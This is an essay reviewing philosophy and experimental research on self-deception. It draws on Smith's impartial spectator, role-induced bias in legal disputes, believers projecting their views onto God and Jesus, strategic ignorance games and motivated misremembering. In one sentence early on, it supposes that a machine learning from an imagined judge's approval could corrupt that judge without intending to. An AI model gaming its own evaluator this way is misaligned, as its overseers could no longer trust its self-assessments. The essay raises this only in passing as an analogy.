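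The other phrase, "purposely turn away our view", does describe self-deceivers such as Beth, a twelve-year-old in an example of Mele's. Her father has died, and she likes to look at photographs of the two of them playing together. She deliberately stops herself from remembering how often he left her behind to play ball with her brothers, and she comes to believe, falsely, that he loved her more than anyone else. She does this to avoid pain and never intends to give herself a false belief. Smith's self-deceivers have the same motive. He says that they avoid circumstances which "might" count against them, so they need only suspect what they would find.

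His description of people who revive old hatreds is harder to fit to Mele's account. They do it "by artifice" and out of shame, which suggests that they half know they were unjust and are working towards a result. But they don't need a divided mind to do this. The seller can deliberately make himself angry with the buyer again without having to trick himself about the horse. The anger will then make the price look fair, and it may do so even if he remembers how he worked himself up.

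People can therefore corrupt the inner judge without planning to. A person who wants to be acquitted, and suspects he might not be, can get his acquittal through many small choices about what to think about. A machine that learned from an imagined judge's approval might also corrupt its judge without setting out to. The lack of a plan is a poor excuse for the seller, who may honestly say that he never meant to fool himself but did choose to stop thinking about the three lame days.

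## Do people bend their idea of what an impartial judge would say?

The man who sold the lame horse made up the stranger who judges him, so nobody can check whether he has imagined the stranger fairly. Economists and psychologists have studied cases that are easier to check. Some gave people opposite sides of a dispute and asked them to predict what a real judge would decide. If two people read the same file and their predictions differ according to which side they are on, at least one of them has bent their idea of what the judge would say. Others asked religious believers what God or Jesus thinks about public questions, and compared the answers with the believers' own opinions.

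Neither method tests conscience directly. The participants argued for a side or gave an opinion about taxes or abortion, and none had to justify something bad they had done. But they had to work out what somebody else would think, just as anyone who consults Smith's inner judge does.

### One case file, two sides

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1998) point out that few disputes go to trial. Most people who quarrel over an injury never go before a judge, so they decide whether to settle based on what they imagine a judge would say.

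*Role-Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2012) describes an experiment on this that the same three researchers published with the economist Colin Camerer in 1993. They randomly assigned people to be the plaintiff or the defendant in a deliberately ambiguous injury case. Each person first predicted the award that a real judge had already made, and earned a bonus of at most $1 for coming close. The two sides then bargained over a settlement within a range of $10, and their earnings depended on the result.

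Plaintiffs and defendants predicted different awards from the judge, each leaning towards their own side. They also disagreed about what settlement would be fair, and their roles biased these views more than their predictions. That may be because it is harder to fool oneself about another person's opinion than about one's own. It may also be because the researchers paid for accurate predictions of the award, so a biased guess could cost money.

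The researchers thought that the wish to earn more had led the two sides to different ideas of fairness, and so to different predictions of what the judge would decide. A plaintiff might think it fair for the person who caused an injury to pay for all of it, while the defendant might think it fair to share a loss when both were careless. Each could defend his principle to a stranger. People can also draw on other principles. Gächter and Riedl, two economists, observe that negotiators often feel entitled to something because of past claims, custom or the way things already are, and that these feelings matter whatever the law says.

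*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues, 1995) makes this explanation less likely. The case, according to lecture notes from MIT, was an accident between a motorcycle and a car. Both sides got the same file, and the researchers again paid them to predict a neutral judge's award. Some participants learned which side they were on before reading the file, and others only afterwards. The bias depended on people knowing their role before they read. If they had picked whichever principle favored their side, they could have done so just as easily after reading. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) concludes that the bias comes from evaluating the information selectively, which puts the fault in people's account of the case.

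The horse seller always considers the evidence knowing that he is the seller. If he had heard that the horse was lame on three days, all with wet roads, before he knew whether he would be buying or selling it, he would probably have noticed that wet roads don't rule out real lameness. By the time he asks what a stranger would think, he has already decided which facts matter, and the stranger he imagines judges only those.

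Babcock and Loewenstein also describe a field study of teachers' unions and school boards negotiating in Pennsylvania, where they found the same bias in what each side thought fair. The paper behind it, by Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein, is about whom each side compared itself with. This is much closer to a change of standard, like the horse seller's when he measures himself against other dealers. But the evidence is weaker than in the laboratory. The notes from MIT list the objections: negotiators may say what helps them bargain instead of what they believe, some other factor may explain the pattern, and nobody randomly assigned people to be teachers or board members.

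In the laboratory, too, the bias cost both sides money. In Thompson and Loewenstein's (1992) *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, pairs of people bargained during a strike that cost them both money until they agreed. Each person's judgment of what was fair leaned towards their own side. Babcock and Loewenstein say that the bias causes negotiations to fail, and that training against it can make failures less common.

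*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019) is a laboratory replication of the 1995 experiment. In a separate study, Stark and Milyavsky assigned 468 law students from twelve American law schools to act for the plaintiff or the defendant in a simulated injury case, and asked them to predict the judge's decision and name a fair settlement. They took it as established that lawyers and law students are, on average, overconfident and self-serving about fairness once they represent somebody, and wanted to know whether people who dislike ambiguity are more biased than others.

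### Predicting the verdict after the argument is over

People with money riding on a verdict may bend their predictions toward the outcome they hope for. Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner, of a Max Planck Institute in Bonn, removed the financial stake. They had 149 students, again assigned to sides at random, imagine being interns for the prosecution or the defence in a theft case. A company accused an employee of taking money from its safe. Few people knew the access code, a witness was confident of having seen him there, and he drove the same uncommon type of car that someone had noticed at the scene. In his favour, somebody had seen him shortly afterwards in a place that was hard to reach so quickly.

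The students spent twenty minutes sketching a speech for their side. Then they had to say how a German court had decided the case, and a right answer earned them €5 on top of €12 for coming. The researchers had shown the same evidence to four judges in Oldenburg, and three of them would have convicted.

By then nobody had any reason to favour a side, and favouring one could only cost money. Even so, the prosecution's interns predicted a conviction 14 percentage points more often than the defence's interns did. They also thought it 16 points more probable that the man was guilty. (They did better out of the bonus as well, but only because the court happened to agree with them.)

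Engel and Glöckner also measured how the students' ratings of evidence had changed. Before the case, the students had rated the same kinds of evidence in harmless stories. In one, a bystander was 95 per cent sure he had recognised a person who brought flowers for a colleague, and the students rated how likely he was to be right. When they rated the evidence again after the case, on the same scale, their ratings had shifted in favour of their own side, mainly because they gave less importance to evidence that conflicted with it.

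This was a change in the students' account of the case. They had all read the same instruction to require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The shift in how guilty the man seemed is enough to explain their different predictions, without supposing that the prosecution's interns also came to think courts tolerate more doubt.

Engel and Glöckner attribute the shift to how people make sense of a complicated case. People look for the most coherent story about what happened, and as they come to favor one story, they give more weight to the facts that fit it and less to those that don't. Once they have settled on a story, they interpret new facts in light of it, so it tends to persist even when they no longer want it to. The bias remained in two further experiments, which supports this explanation. One offered a larger reward for accuracy. In the other, the interns kept their roles but predicted the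 verdict to prepare for plea bargaining, where a biased guess would hurt their own side.

The students in Bonn still judged the evidence as partisans because they had sorted it while they were on a side. They did so even though they felt no shame about the theft and no longer had a side to defend, which should have made it easy to judge as a stranger would. The horse seller could do the same to himself without any anger at the buyer. If he spends the evening preparing what he'll say if the buyer comes back, he may believe it the next morning, even if by then he sincerely wants to know whether he did wrong. A longer wait might help him. Engel and Glöckner cite earlier work in which such shifts in how people saw the evidence disappeared after some time, whereas their own students made their predictions immediately.

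Wanting to win still matters. Engel and Glöckner report experiments in which Dan Simon and colleagues asked people to investigate a case of cheating at a university on behalf of either the university or the student. The participants were told to be fair and objective, but they came to hope that their side would win, and those who hoped more strongly were more biased. This hope seemed to bias them partly by distorting how they saw the evidence and partly more directly.

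The legal scholar Spamann (2024) found a much larger effect among law students who prepared a mock argument before the Supreme Court in a real case, *U.S. v. Newman*. Over half of those he randomly assigned to argue for the petitioner, the party that had brought the case to the Court, predicted that the petitioner would win. Fewer than a fifth of those assigned to the other side did. Students playing the justices fell in between. The students had spent 40 minutes or less on the case in their roles.

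Some of Spamann's students learned their role five days ahead, before they had begun reading about the law. Others learned it only half an hour before the argument, and their predictions differed more. The 1995 experiment suggests that people avoid bias if they read the file before they know their side, which is hard to reconcile with this result. The difference may be that Spamann's students then had to argue. Even after reading impartially, someone who spends half an hour collecting points for one side has plenty of time to become partial.

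Spamann prefers the neutral term "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning" because, as Engel and Glöckner found, the bias persists after any motive for it is gone. In a revised version of the paper, he adds that the cause matters little in practice, since a lawyer who predicts wrongly will plan badly either way. The cause matters more for self-deceit, which on Mele's account requires a desire behind the bias. If an intern writes a speech because it is his job and then misjudges the case, his mistake need not come from any wish of his. The seller doesn't have that excuse, since nobody assigned him his side of the argument.

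### What believers think God thinks

People who imagine God's opinion will not hear from God that they have it wrong, whereas a judge in Oldenburg can contradict a student's prediction. Smith's complaint that fanatics attribute their own prejudices to God is an old one. *The faces of God in America*, a study of how Americans picture God, quotes the Greek philosopher Xenophanes, who said that if horses could draw, they would draw gods that looked like horses.

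Epley, Converse, Delbosc and colleagues (2009) tested the idea in seven studies, some on nationally representative samples, in *Believers' estimates of God's beliefs are more egocentric*. They first asked believers for their own views on important social and ethical issues, and what they thought God and other people believed. In each of the first four studies, people's own views were more closely related to the views they attributed to God than to those they attributed to other people.

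A correlation doesn't show which opinion came first, since devout people may have taken their views from what they think God holds. So in the next two studies, the researchers changed participants' own beliefs. Participants' estimates of God's beliefs changed in a similar way, while their estimates of other people's beliefs changed less consistently. In the seventh study, the researchers scanned believers' brains. Thinking about God's beliefs produced activity much like thinking about their own beliefs did. It also produced more activity in areas associated with thinking about oneself than thinking about another person's beliefs did. The experiments that changed people's beliefs are the strongest evidence, and the scans are the weakest because people can use the same area of the brain for different kinds of thinking.

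These questions were mostly about what is right, so the change was mainly in the standard. But an opinion about a social issue also depends on facts. A man who decides that a policy doesn't help the people it is meant for may conclude that God opposes it too, even though his idea of charity, and the one he attributes to God, haven't changed.

Much of this can also be explained without vanity. Someone who believes that the death penalty is wrong, and that God is never mistaken, has to conclude that God thinks it wrong. He has no such reason to expect that his neighbour agrees. If new arguments convince him that the death penalty is right, he has to change his estimate of God's opinion to stay consistent, but he has no reason to change his estimate of his neighbour's. Epley and colleagues found roughly this pattern.

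The same reasoning applies to the impartial spectator. Anyone who has thought a question through honestly will expect the spectator to share his conclusion. It would be strange to say that silence about a lame horse is harmless but that a fair and informed onlooker would condemn it. A person's agreement with his imagined spectator therefore proves nothing against him, and we have to ask how he formed his opinion.

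But if the seller works out God's opinion, or the spectator's, by consulting his own, he learns nothing about whether his own is right. He may still feel reassured, as if someone else had agreed with him. Epley and colleagues describe inferences about God's beliefs as a moral compass that depends heavily on the believer's existing views. According to the University of Chicago's summary of the research, such inferences may also point people further in the direction they already face.

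According to the summary, however, the researchers say that God's presumed beliefs may still guide people who are uncertain of their own. This fits Smith's rule that other people's opinions matter to us in proportion to our uncertainty. A person with no opinion on a question has nothing to project, so he has to look to scripture, a priest or his idea of God's character. But people are seldom uncertain about the conduct they most need to examine, because they have usually already found a reason for it.

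### A Jesus who takes your side

Unlike the God of Epley's questions, Jesus left recorded teachings, which ought to make his views harder to bend. In *How Christians Reconcile Their Personal Political Views*, Ross, Lelkes and Russell (2012) asked American Christians where Jesus would stand in politics if he were alive today. They surveyed 1,256 members of an online panel, of whom 787 called themselves Christian. The scale ran from 1 (extremely liberal) to 100 (extremely conservative).

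They compared 213 liberals with 261 conservatives. On average the liberals placed themselves at about 21 and Jesus at 27, while the conservatives placed themselves at 77 and Jesus at 73. The two groups were 56 points apart in their own views and 46 points apart on Jesus, so the gap between the two Jesuses was about four-fifths as wide as the gap between the people imagining them. Ross and colleagues left out anyone at the exact middle of the scale, which makes the groups look further apart on both measures. But the correlation between people's own position and the one they gave Jesus was also high, at 0.70. (A correlation of 1 would mean that either position could be predicted perfectly from the other, and 0 that they were unrelated.)

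The pattern held on particular issues. On raising taxes on the rich to help the poor, the groups' own views differed by 45 points, and the views they attributed to Jesus differed by 43. On gay marriage the figures were 54 and 45. Protestants tended to place Jesus closer to their own views, at an average distance of 19 points over the survey's four issues, compared with 24 for Catholics. Catholics may find it harder to settle such questions alone because their church has an official position on several of them, but the survey did not test this.

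Conservatives admitted that Jesus would be more liberal than they were about taxes and illegal immigrants, and liberals admitted that he would be more conservative than they were about abortion and gay marriage. Kunda's argument that people need a justification they could show to a dispassionate observer may explain why neither group simply gave Jesus its own opinions. A liberal who knows the Bible and what most churches teach would have trouble imagining a Jesus who agreed with him about everything.

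Both groups also thought that Jesus would go further than they did on the issues where their politics already matched their idea of his teaching. Liberals said he would be even more liberal about taxes and immigrants, and conservatives said he would be even stricter about abortion and marriage. Ross and colleagues had predicted this, because believers idealise Jesus and know their own limits. So people did imagine a judge who would find some fault with them. But a liberal who imagines Jesus telling him to be more generous does not suffer much, since the criticism confirms that he is on the right side.

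Ross and colleagues also asked whether Jesus' teachings on personal morality or those on fellowship and caring for the less fortunate matter more to being a good Christian. Half of the liberals and two-thirds of the conservatives said that they matter equally. Fellowship was the choice of 41 per cent of liberals and 14 per cent of conservatives, while 9 per cent of liberals and 21 per cent of conservatives chose morality. People can therefore admit that Jesus disagrees with them on one matter without expecting him to judge them much more harshly, if they think he cares more about another. Without changing any rule, the horse seller might grant that an impartial onlooker disapproves of not mentioning a lame leg, but suppose that the onlooker cares far more about whether a man feeds his children.

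### Was it projection or a wish?

Some people assume an impartial judge would share their opinions because they have nothing better to go on, or because they think their opinions are true. Others change their idea of what the judge would say because they want his approval. Either way the imagined judge agrees with them, so his agreement alone can't show which has happened. The difference matters because someone who only assumed the judge agreed with him would give up the flattering verdict once he saw better evidence, while someone who wants the verdict will look for faults in the evidence.

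The bargaining experiments are the best evidence that wishes bias judgment. Participants had no opinion about the motorcycle accident before the researchers assigned them sides at random, so they could not have been projecting an old conviction. Each side then favored the outcome that would earn it more money. The interns in Bonn and Spamann's law students show that people need hardly any wish to become biased, and that they stay biased after the wish has gone. The studies of God's beliefs are the best evidence for projection, since participants gained nothing from having God agree with them, apart from any comfort they took in it.

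Ross and colleagues suggest that their results arise because Christians feel uncomfortable when their politics conflict with their faith, and reduce the discomfort by adjusting their idea of Jesus. This fits their finding that the correlation between people's own views and those they gave Jesus was 0.76 among people who identified strongly with Christianity, who had the most to lose from a conflict, and 0.55 among the others. But devout people may also have taken more of their politics from their faith, which would produce the same difference.

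Ross and colleagues admit that a survey cannot show which way the influence runs. Some people may have chosen their politics because they cared about one part of Christian teaching more than another. Family, community or a general respect for authority may also have shaped both their politics and their religious views. Liberal and conservative Christians usually attend different churches and hear different sermons. The researchers suspect that much of the adjusting happens collectively, as church leaders stress some teachings and pass over others, and as members of a congregation help one another to justify what they already do. A person who grew up in such a church may have learned a view of Jesus that suits them without having distorted it themselves, much as someone raised in one of Smith's factions may inherit its standard.

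Ross and colleagues suggest an experiment that would come closer to an answer. Researchers could remind some Christians but not others how far their opinions are from scripture, and see whether the reminded group places Jesus's views closer to their own than the others do. People who were merely projecting ought to place his views further from their own, since they have just heard evidence of what he taught. Ross and colleagues add that even a clear result would show only that people can change their idea of the judge for comfort, not how often this is why American Christians disagree about Jesus.

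## How do people avoid knowing or remembering their own wrongs?

People can control what the imagined judge finds out without changing their idea of him or his rules. The horse seller can do this before the sale, by not learning that the leg is bad, or afterwards, by forgetting how much he knew. Economists and psychologists have studied both methods in experiments with small sums of money, where the rule of fairness is simple and the facts are easy to avoid.

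### A button that costs nothing to press

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had one student in each pair choose between option A, which paid the student $6 and a partner $1, and option B, which paid each of them $5. When students could see all four amounts, 74 per cent chose B, giving up a dollar so that the partner would get four more.

Other students saw only their own payments. They knew there was an even chance that the partner's payments were reversed, so that A gave the partner $5 and B gave the partner $1, which would make A better for both people. They could find out by clicking a button, at no cost, but 44 per cent never did. Among students whose interests conflicted with their partner's, everyone who had not looked took the $6, and only 37 per cent overall chose B. The researchers concluded that many people who share when they know what both people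 will get do so mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

A student who doesn't click doesn't have to think it fair to gain a dollar when it costs someone else four. He doesn't have to believe anything false either, since he knows the chances are even, so the partner would get $3 on average from either option. His choice of A is quite defensible given what he knew, but his failure to find out is harder to defend.

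The horse seller could also avoid finding out that his horse is lame. Suppose it had limped only once, and a farrier next door had offered to look at the leg for free. The seller says he is too busy and sells the horse that afternoon. He doesn't know that it is lame, so he has not yet deceived himself about the horse. He begins to deceive himself when he thinks that he would have told the buyer if he had known, even though he turned the farrier away because he might have had to tell the buyer what the farrier found.

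The students who didn't click may just have been lazy or impatient for their money, or have thought it less wrong to do nothing than to act. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed these reasons by giving students at Emory University two folders, one of which revealed the partner's payments. Each student had to open one or the other, and nobody, including the researchers, could tell what any student had chosen. Of these students, 53 per cent opened the folder that kept them ignorant, and all of them took the larger payment. When the amounts were visible, 78 per cent shared, compared with 22 per cent when the amounts were hidden and interests conflicted. Only 54 students took part, half of them as partners with nothing to decide, so each percentage describes a handful of people. Most of the few who looked and found a conflict also took the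 $6, unlike in the original experiment.

### How often do people look away?

*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra, Leib and colleagues, 2023) combined the results of experiments of this kind, covering 6,531 people. On average, 40 per cent avoided easily available information. When people could avoid the information, they made the altruistic choice 15.6 percentage points less often than when researchers gave it to them.

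Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, looked more closely at 14 published studies that used the game itself. The median share of people who stayed ignorant was again 44 per cent, but the studies ranged from 16 to 73 per cent. The design of the screen explains part of this range. In a 2014 experiment by Grossman, ignorance was most common when people would stay ignorant unless they asked to see the payments. It fell sharply when they had to choose one way or the other, and fell again when they would see the payments unless they declined. In a 2025 experiment he ran with Hua and two Norwegian colleagues, far fewer people stayed ignorant when they decided on one screen whether to look and on the next how to split the money.

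Some experiments have not found this effect. *Strategic Ignorance with Third-Party Information Provision* (2023), a research plan, describes an online experiment with 116 pairs. People chose selfishly more often when the partner's payments were hidden, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.148). About half of the recruits had dropped out before the experiment began, which may have contributed to this result. In an earlier experiment by Lind, Nyborg and Pauls, with a charity in place of the partner, 78 per cent of people looked at the hidden payments, and hiding them made no significant difference to how selfishly people chose.

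After the failed attempt, the researchers redesigned their screens so they wouldn't draw attention to the choice of looking. They planned to run their main experiment only if enough people then avoided the information. This was reasonable, since they couldn't study what reduces ignorance without some people choosing it. But if other teams also tune their experiments this way, the 40 per cent figure measures how often people look away when the setting makes it easy. We shouldn't expect the same rate in other settings, such as buying a horse or eating meat, where looking away may be easier or harder.

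### Excuse or inattention?

Linh Vu, the first author of the meta-analysis, describes a test of people's motives in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. When researchers showed everyone the partner's payments, 55 per cent shared. Among people who had to ask for this information, and did, the rate was 7 percentage points higher. If people failed to ask only because they were distracted or confused, generous and selfish people would have failed equally often, and the two rates would be the same. Vu concludes that some people stayed ignorant on purpose, at least partly because they needed an excuse.

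Some people may ignore the button without wanting an excuse, however, because they will take the $6 whatever happens and have no use for the information. This would also leave a higher proportion of generous people among those who look, but it can't be the whole explanation. Out of 100 people, about 60 look, and 62 per cent of those, or 37, share. If researchers had shown all 100 the payments, about 55 would have shared, so about 18 of the 40 who didn't look would have shared if they had known. This is only a rough guide, because it treats averages from different experiments as if they described one group. Those 18 either overlooked the chance to find out or preferred not to know, and Vu's comparison can't separate the two.

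In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, Exley and Kessler (2023) tried to separate image concerns from other reasons for avoiding information. They added control conditions in which avoiding the information could not protect anyone's image, and kept the rest of the game the same. Among 6,421 people, image mattered, but much less than one might have expected. In an earlier version of the paper, with 4,626 people, they reported that 66 to 81 per cent of the avoidance remained when image could not be the reason. If that range held for the 40 people in 100 who don't look, between 8 and 14 of them would be protecting their image. The abstract of the published paper does not repeat the range.

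The rest aren't necessarily innocent. Exley and Kessler found signs of laziness, inattention and confusion, but also signs that people wanted to avoid bad news and to avoid weighing their own interest against another person's. The seller who sends the farrier away because he hates bad news may never think about his own character, but the buyer is no better off.

Inattention alone doesn't explain everything either. Grossman and Joël van der Weele found that people readily press the button when ignorance would no longer excuse a selfish choice, although an inattentive person should miss it just as often. People also look less when looking costs more, and they stay ignorant more often when they have to hurry. Grossman and Hua think the same screen may prompt some people to look for an excuse while others fail to notice the button. The best current estimate is that a minority of those who look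 away do so to protect their self-image, but the estimate of that minority's size comes from one pair of researchers.

### When does the rule apply?

People who avoid a fact may also be avoiding an obligation. Kai Spiekermann and Arne Weiss, whose work Grossman and Hua review, explain the experiments by distinguishing two ways of following a norm, a shared rule about how people should behave. Some people think their duty depends on the facts, so they have to find them out, while others think it depends on what they believe, so they can avoid the duty by not learning anything that would trigger it. For example, a seller who thinks he must disclose any lameness he knows of in an animal can follow that rule perfectly by making sure he knows of none. He persuades himself that the norm doesn't apply to him without weakening the norm itself.

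Smith's impartial spectator wouldn't accept this, since he is well informed and would ask why the seller sent the farrier away. Real spectators are sometimes more forgiving. Björn Bartling, Florian Engl and Roberto Weber found that ignorance can protect people from blame. So a person who builds his inner judge from the reactions of people around him may end up with a judge who accepts ignorance as an excuse.

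According to Grossman and Hua, people see ignorance as less wrong when the selfish choice is unlikely to hurt anybody. This is partly reasonable, because a man who thinks there is one chance in a thousand that his horse is lame has little reason to pay for an examination. But he can also use the low risk as an excuse to skip a free one. And if he tells himself the risk is lower than it is, he is deceiving himself about the horse.

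In a 2025 experiment, Hua found that asking people what they believed others did made them far less likely to stay ignorant, though he could not say why. The question may have made them think about what others would expect of them, or it may just have made them notice the button that revealed the information.

The presence of another person can have the same effect. In the experiment with the charity, 94 per cent of people looked for themselves when they knew that someone else might tell them anyway. This resembles Smith's claim that a real spectator wakes the inner judge. But the later Norwegian collaboration found that such an informer does not always stop people from trying to avoid the information. When Ivan Soraperra and colleagues let people pick an adviser, the roughly one in four who did not want to know sought out advisers who kept quiet. People who can choose whom to ask may therefore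 learn no more of the truth from a real spectator than from an imagined one.

A few people avoid information for the opposite reason, to help themselves stick to a generous choice. Some participants in experiments have avoided learning about payments for this reason, as a man selling a lame horse might refuse to hear how much he could get by hiding the lameness. Grossman and Hua think this is rare and often disappears when researchers slightly change the wording or the sums.

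### Remembering a more generous self

People know what they did right after doing it, but they can forget it later. *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions* (Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 3,190 people. In each, participants decided five times how much of a sum to keep and how much to give to an anonymous stranger. They then did arithmetic problems for a few minutes. Next, the researchers unexpectedly asked them what percentage they had given on average, and paid them for remembering correctly. People tended to remember giving more than they had.

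In all but the first experiment, the researchers also asked people beforehand how much it would be fair to give. Only those who then gave less than their own standard remembered giving more than they had. This group made up between a quarter and a third of the participants. People who gave little but thought it was fair remembered accurately. So the people who misremembered kept the standard they had broken and changed their memory of what they gave.

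People who already know which side they are on might state a standard that suits them. In one experiment, half of the people stated their standard before learning whether they would divide the money or receive it, and half stated it afterwards. The timing made no difference to the results.

People who had given less than they thought fair mostly made mistakes in their own favour, while those who had given more than their own standard made mistakes about as often in one direction as in the other. Reasonable guessing doesn't explain this difference. If people who had forgotten the exact amounts had guessed that they did what they usually think fair, those who had given more should have remembered giving less. Many of those who had fallen short made no mistakes, and in the third experiment, where even a small mistake reduced the payment, fewer than half of them misremembered.

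In the last experiment, new participants had no choice. Each had to make the same five transfers as somebody in the previous experiment and was told that he was not responsible for them. If selfish choices were simply harder to remember, these people should have made the same flattering mistakes. Those who had to repeat the choices of people who had fallen short did remember less accurately than others, but they did not significantly overstate how much they had given.

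The result was less clear among people whose forced choices broke their own standards. They still remembered giving more than they had, with an effect of 0.28 standard deviations, against 0.40 for people who had chosen freely. Carlson and colleagues then separated the forced group by how responsible they said they felt. Those who felt no responsibility showed no bias, while those who felt some showed a bias of 0.50. We would expect this if guilt drives the forgetting. But the researchers acknowledge that they did not assign people to feel responsible, and those who felt responsible may have differed in other ways.

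People might also have remembered correctly and given up part of the bonus to report a more generous figure. Carlson and colleagues think this unlikely because the choices were anonymous and people who cared more about making a good impression barely differed from the rest. A few may still have exaggerated slightly without quite believing the figure they gave, since doing so cost them very little. All five experiments come from one team and involve trivial sums that people recalled within minutes.

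Carlson and colleagues, however, expect people to remember a grave harm, or one that others witnessed, because strong emotion fixes events in memory. The seller will probably not forget that the horse was lame, but he may well falsely remember mentioning some stiffness, or asking £38 instead of £40. People in the experiments misremembered more when they had given different amounts each time, and a seller looking back on twenty sales can likewise overestimate how often he was candid.

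Carlson and colleagues suggest two ways people might come to misremember their selfish choices. They may pay little attention to a selfish choice while making it, and so never store it properly. Or they may store it accurately and later suppress it, until more creditable choices come to mind first. Smith's remark about turning away from unwelcome circumstances fits the second better, because his self-deceivers turn away after their passions have cooled.

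### What a good opinion of oneself is worth

In both kinds of experiment, people seem to value a good opinion of themselves. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) reviews the economic research built on this idea, which treats identity as a person's beliefs about their own traits, values, goals and social ties. People want to keep the beliefs they prize, so they avoid some information and some decisions, and they remember selectively. They also learn what they are like partly by watching what they do, which economists call self-signalling.

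An invented example shows how this makes it worthwhile to manage the evidence. Suppose there are 100 honest and 100 dishonest horse dealers, and each can tell which kind he is only from what he remembers doing. Half of each kind have had a lame horse to sell. Of these, 45 honest and 5 dishonest dealers told the buyer, and 5 honest and 45 dishonest ones hid it. The other 100 dealers never had a lame horse.

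A dealer who remembers telling the buyer about a lameness should think it 90 per cent likely that he is honest, and one who remembers hiding a lameness should think it 10 per cent likely. A dealer who remembers doing neither should think it 50 per cent likely, provided he never forgets. The table gives the chance that each dealer would assign to being honest if dealers who hid a lameness always forgot it.

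| What he did | He remembers everything | He forgets, and doesn't allow for it | He forgets, and allows for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the buyer | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Hid the lameness | 10% | 50% | 37% |
| Never had a lame horse | 50% | 50% | 37% |
| Average of all 200 dealers | 50% | 60% | 50% |

Suppose each percentage point is worth 40p to our seller. If he will remember the sale, telling the buyer brings him £15 for the horse and £36 in self-esteem, or £51. Hiding the lameness brings him £40 for the horse and £4 in self-esteem, or £44, so he tells the buyer. If he can count on forgetting, hiding it brings him £40 for the horse and £20 in self-esteem, or £60, so he keeps quiet. His wish to think well of himself keeps him honest only if he expects to remember.

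This effect is limited, as the last column shows, because a dealer who knows that he forgets shameful sales should be suspicious of a blank memory. Of the 150 dealers with a blank memory, 55 are honest, which gives the 37 per cent. Forgetting still helps a dealer who hid a lameness, but it harms the dealers who never had a lame horse, because they can no longer be sure of their innocence, and on average the dealers gain nothing. If every dealer had once had a lame horse to sell, a blank memory could only mean that he had hidden the lameness, and forgetting would be useless. So the dealers as a group can think too well of themselves only if they underestimate how much they forget.

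Something similar applies to people who don't press the button. Grossman and van der Weele used the game to look for self-signalling. A person who looks and then takes the $6 has clear evidence that he is selfish. If he never looks, he has only weak evidence, since many people fail to look because they are lazy or confused, and he can suppose he is one of them.

Even if the seller forgets the sale, the buyer still has the lame horse and has no reason to forget who sold it to him.

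## Do fixed moral rules cure self-deceit?

Smith's remedy for self-deceit is to settle on rules of conduct in advance. He says people are not left entirely to "the delusions of self-love", because by watching how others behave they gradually form general rules about what to do and what to avoid. Once these rules are habitual, a person can use them to correct the mistakes that self-love leads him to make about his own case. For example, a horse dealer who resolved years ago to tell buyers about every fault he knows of has little left to decide when a lame horse comes into his yard.

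### Judging when there is nothing to gain

Suppose the dealer, as a young man, hears that somebody sold a blind mare to a widow. He is disgusted, and hearing everyone around him say the same satisfies him that he sees the matter properly. He would hate people to feel that way about him, so he resolves never to do such a thing. Smith describes this process for actions that shock people, and a similar one in which people admire an action and look for chances to do the same.

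The young man judged well because the mare was not his and he got none of the money. When he has a lame horse of his own and £25 at stake, he may feel that silence is harmless. Smith holds that moral rules rest on feelings, but a rule can still reasonably overrule the feeling of the moment. The rule draws on many reactions that he had when he stood to gain nothing, and that other people shared, while his feeling in the yard is a single reaction he has when he stands to profit.

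The rule also lets him judge before he is in the yard, where he would be most biased. Once there, he only has to recognise that this is the kind of thing he decided long ago never to do.

### The man of furious resentment

Smith's main illustration is a man in a rage who wants his enemy dead. If the man had never thought about such revenge before, Smith says, he would certainly have concluded that it was just and that every impartial spectator would approve. But he has seen how horrible bloody revenge looks when other people take it, and unless his upbringing was very unusual, he has made it an inviolable rule never to do so himself. Normally his respect for the rule stops him.

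Smith doesn't claim that a fixed rule always works. A man may resolve one moment to keep his rule and avoid a life of shame, and the next moment to break it. Worn out by wavering, he finally acts from a kind of despair, like someone who throws himself over a precipice to escape an enemy. All this time he trembles, because he knows he is about to do what he has always condemned in others.

Here the man still kills, but the rule keeps him from deceiving himself into believing that a fair onlooker would take his side. A rule can therefore cure self-deceit, but whether it also prevents the wrong depends on how strong the passion is.

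Smith thinks rules matter in ordinary life as well as in a murderous rage. In the next chapter he describes a man whose friend visits when he is in a bad mood. The visit seems an intrusion, and the man would treat his friend coldly if he acted on his mood, but his habitual respect for the rules of politeness prevents it. Similarly, someone who feels little gratitude to a benefactor can still visit him, speak well of him and repay him, without any hypocrisy. Smith admits that such a man will miss small kindnesses that a truly grateful one would never overlook. He still recommends rules because almost anyone can learn to behave decently, even though hardly anyone feels exactly the right thing on every occasion.

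### Nathan's parable

Joseph Butler had looked to other people's cases for a cure a generation earlier, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*, which New World Encyclopedia's *Joseph Butler* dates to 1726. He retells the biblical story of King David, who committed adultery with Bathsheba and arranged the death of her husband, Uriah. Nearly a year later, David had shown no sign of remorse. The prophet Nathan then told him about a rich man who spared his own flocks and took a poor man's only lamb to feed a guest. When David furiously declared that the man must die, Nathan replied, "Thou art the man."

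David judged the rich man as the young dealer judged whoever sold the blind mare. He already knew that murder and adultery were wrong, but this didn't help him until Nathan made him see his own conduct in the story. Butler says people often agree with a sermon against a vice they practise, and even go further than the preacher, while persuading themselves that it doesn't apply to them. A rule helps only someone who recognises that it covers his own case, and David needed a real spectator to see that.

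Butler tells people without a Nathan that they should assume they are a good deal biased towards themselves until close observation gives them a reason to think otherwise. He also suggests they imagine an enemy who knows them thoroughly and wants to ruin their reputation, and ask which fault he would attack. Almost anyone can answer at once, and should then examine that part of their character, though they may turn out to be innocent. Imagining an enemy has an advantage over imagining a neutral stranger, because thinking like an enemy makes the horse seller look for the awkward questions himself.

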